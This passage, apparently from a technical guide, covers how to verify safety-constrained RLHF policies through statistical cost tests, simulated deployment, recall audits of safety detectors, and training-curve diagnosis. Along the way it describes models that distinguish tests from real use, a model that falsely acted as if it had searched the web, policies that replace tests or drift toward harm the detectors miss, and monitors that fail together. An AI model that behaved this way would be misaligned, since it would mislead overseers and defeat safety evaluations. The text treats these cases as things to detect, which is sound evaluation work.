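2. Train the policy on the rest with an adjustable multiplier, under a tightened cost limit.
3. Let the policy answer the reserved prompts, and score the answers with the cost model.
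4. Accept the policy only if the average cost stays under the limit d with a margin for sampling error. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

The condition in the last step is

$$\hat C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le d$$

where Ĉ is the average cost of the m test responses and s is their standard deviation. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted chance of error. At δ = 0.1, the value in the experiments, t is about 1.28. If s is 5, the margin for 4,000 responses is 0.10, so a policy with an average cost of −0.05 would fail a limit of zero and one with −0.15 would pass.

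The tightened limit in training has the same form but a much larger margin, partly because training compares many versions of the policy on the same data. With batches of 128 responses and s = 5, training must target an average about 2.5 below the limit, roughly 25 times the margin in the final test.

HC-RLHF guarantees a probability of at most δ that it will return a policy over the limit. With δ = 0.1, this is weaker than guaranteeing that an accepted policy has a 90% chance of meeting the limit. If training always produced policies just over the limit, about one in ten would pass the check, and every accepted policy would exceed the limit. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for a large sample.

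Passing the test shows only that the cost model's average score meets the constraint, which does not establish that the trained model is safe. The score is also hard to interpret in the experiments because the cost model learned only from harm rankings. Its training left out Safe RLHF's classification terms, so an average below zero does not correspond to any particular level of harm.

The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. With Llama, they tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. With Qwen2-1.5B, they ran 30 trials on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, and no policy exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials count as independent, the failure rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence. The trials show that the tightened limit worked, but because every policy also passed the final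 test, they don't show whether the test can detect a policy that exceeds the limit.

An outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 prompts per model. With Llama, it rated HC-RLHF less harmful on 46% of prompts and more harmful on 29%. With Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 49% and 33%. Gaps of that size on 100 prompts are borderline statistically significant. They may also come from HC-RLHF's stricter training limit, which a developer could set by hand in Safe RLHF. The final test is the more useful part of HC-RLHF because it works on a policy from any training method.

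### Prompts that resemble real use

The HC-RLHF guarantee assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI made test prompts more realistic. The company took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response.

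When asked to tell tests from real use, a model labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A policy that can make the same distinction might behave better during a test than after release. In the simulated conversations, signs that the model suspected a test were much closer to their level in real use.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. In the categories where it could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. Its worst error involved a model that used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the true figure was 35.2, mainly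 because the simulated environment differed from the real one. A coding agent depends even more on its tools and files, so its test environment needs the same care as its prompts.

Developers without private logs can use public conversations. Predictions from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data.

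### Does the detector still work?

A detector that has lost accuracy still returns scores as usual. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a safety classifier can drop from 95% to 80% accuracy without any error signal until new labels arrive.

A detector's accuracy can also vary between models that were never trained against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found that the gap between a judge's recall and its false positive rate on biology questions was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. An audit therefore needs labels on the trained policy's own responses.

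The labels also have to include responses that the detector passed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on flagged items alone can't give a useful limit on what a filter misses, because the flagged items would look the same even if every passed item were harmful.

Suppose a trained policy writes 10,000 outputs and the detector flags 500. People label all 500, plus a random sample of 300 from the other 9,500.

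| | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful in the labelled sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Passed | 9,500 | 300 | 6 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 406 | 590 |

Six in 300 is 2%, which implies about 190 missed harms among the 9,500 passed outputs. Recall is then 400/590, or 68%, the true harm rate is 5.9%, and the false positive rate is 1.1%. If the developer had assumed 90% recall from an earlier calibration, the flag-rate formula would have given a harm rate of 4.4%.

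The estimate of recall is rough because it depends on six outputs. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.74% to 4.3% for the harm rate among passed outputs, which corresponds to about 70 to 409 missed harms and a recall of 49% to 85%. Only labelling more passed outputs would narrow this range, because people have already labelled every flagged one.

What if the sample of 300 had contained no harm at all? If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

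$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 outputs the bound is about 1%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, recommend the exact formula for small medical trials, where seeing no side effects can create false confidence. In the example above, clean samples of different sizes would support these conclusions with 95% confidence:

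| Clean sample | Harm rate among passed outputs, at most | Missed harms, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 475 | 46% |
| 299 | 1% | 95 | 81% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 47 | 89% |
| 1,350 | 0.22% | 21 | 95% |

Halving the bound on missed harm takes about twice as many labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no method of choosing which outputs to label can avoid this scaling without an assumption about where the harm lies. The bound also has to be compared with the overall rate of harmful outputs. If 1% of all outputs are harmful and missed harms make up at most 0.5% of all outputs, recall could be as low as 50%.

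*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the same problem in legal document searches. In one example with 100 labels from each group and a true recall of 25%, the average estimate was 31%. Small samples often contain no missed documents, which makes recall look perfect and gives people who evaluate their own search an incentive to keep the sample small. Webber also found that intervals based on a normal distribution were often too narrow.

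Sampling can be more efficient if the developer groups passed outputs by detector score and labels more of those just below the flagging cut-off, where harm is probably more common. The developer then has to weight each group's result by the group's size. The developer should still label a substantial sample of the lowest-scoring outputs, because training may have produced harmful outputs that the detector scores very low.

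A developer who retrains the detector on the harms it missed can't use the same labels to certify the new detector, and needs a fresh sample. The same applies if the developer moves the cut-off in response to the results.

### Is the quality real?

Hidden tests can check whether code works, as long as the policy can't read or replace them. Wong and colleagues disabled the loophole in their coding task before measuring final performance, so a model that had only learned to replace the tests got no credit. For other writing, people can compare responses from the starting model and the trained policy without knowing which is which. A separate scorer costs less than human raters, but it should differ from the quality proxy in training data and underlying model.

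The HC-RLHF experiments show how much the choice of scorer can matter. The table gives the share of comparisons in which HC-RLHF was more helpful than Safe RLHF. The reward-model figures cover only pairs where the cost model rated both responses safe, and the judge's figures count each tie as half a win.

| Starting model | Reward model used in training | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 70% | 63% |
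| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | 64% |

Both scorers favoured HC-RLHF, but for Qwen the advantage was far larger with the reward model than with the other scorer. The prompts differed, so overoptimisation may explain only part of the gap. A developer who saw only the 92% would probably still have expected too much.

Refusals and empty answers should be counted separately for ordinary prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and harmful prompts. If harmless prompts that sound dangerous make up 2% of the total and their refusal rate rises from 20% to 80%, the overall refusal rate rises by only 1.2 percentage points.

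Small changes also take many prompts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8%, a developer needs about 1,050 prompts for each model, or fewer if both models answer the same ones. Wong and colleagues used a simpler warning sign for severe cases. They counted a run as degenerate if its share of correct answers fell below half the starting model's.

### Reading the training curves

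If the final model fails one of these checks, the training curves can help locate the cause. The most useful curves are λ, measured cost, the quality proxy, held-out quality and the refusal rate, plotted separately for each run because averaging over runs can hide oscillation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ and measured cost cycle | λ reacts too strongly or too late | Check whether peaks in λ follow peaks in cost | Reduce λ's step size, add a proportional term or strengthen the KL penalty |
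| λ climbs without end | No useful policy can meet the limit, often because of false alarms | Score known good responses and compare their average cost with the limit | Fix the detector or loosen the limit |
| Measured cost falls while audits find more harm | The policy has moved to harm that the detector misses | Label passed outputs from several checkpoints | Retrain the detector, return to an earlier checkpoint and audit again |
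| Quality proxy rises while held-out quality falls | Overoptimisation | Compare checkpoints using hidden tests or human ratings | Stop earlier, strengthen the KL penalty or retrain the proxy |
| Refusals or empty answers rise | The penalty on false alarms outweighs the reward for good work | Count refusals of harmless prompts and check the average cost of good answers | Reduce false alarms, lower λ or reward useful answers to harmless prompts |

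An increase in λ is easiest to interpret when it is linear. Suppose the detector flags 5% of harmless responses, the limit is 2%, and the step size is 0.1. If a policy gives only harmless responses and the flagged share stays at 5%, λ will rise by 3 every thousand updates. Capping λ would stop the rise but would not make the limit achievable.

A falling safety penalty is the most misleading curve, because it can mean that the model is producing less harm or that the detector is missing more of it. Only labeling outputs can show which is happening, and small audits are noisy. A rise from 6 to 12 harmful outputs between two samples of 300 could still be chance, so a developer who plans to compare checkpoints needs larger samples than one who only wants to detect a serious failure. Running a fixed set of known harmful responses through the detector at each checkpoint also helps and takes little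 extra work, although it can't reveal new kinds of harm.

### Limits of checking

Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one output in 10,000, people would have to label about 30,000 outputs and find no harm. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

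Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a low harm rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from a second, less safe model and weights each one by its probability under the model being checked divided by its probability under the second model. If 50 of 500 responses are harmful and their average weight is 0.001, the estimated harm rate is 0.01%. The second model has to produce the same kinds of harm as the model being checked, which is difficult to arrange.

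*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the second model. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the rare harm. If an automatic scorer labels responses as harmful, though, its mistakes will carry over to the estimates from either method.

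Human auditors also make mistakes, which the audit calculation ignores. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless outputs harmful, about three of the six apparent misses are false alarms, and correcting for them raises estimated recall from 68% to 81%. If they instead overlook a third of the harm among passed outputs, the sample contained nine harmful outputs rather than six, and recall is 58%. A second person can relabel every apparent miss and a random share of the rest of the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also extend their bound to auditors known to catch at least a certain share of harm. If that share is 80%, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%.

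Using a second detector to search the passed outputs is much cheaper than using people, but it may miss the same kinds of violations as the first. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that different monitors miss the same kind of requests, so combining them doesn't solve the problem. A second detector can still help auditors find examples for retraining, but to estimate recall, people also need to label a random sample of the outputs that both detectors passed.
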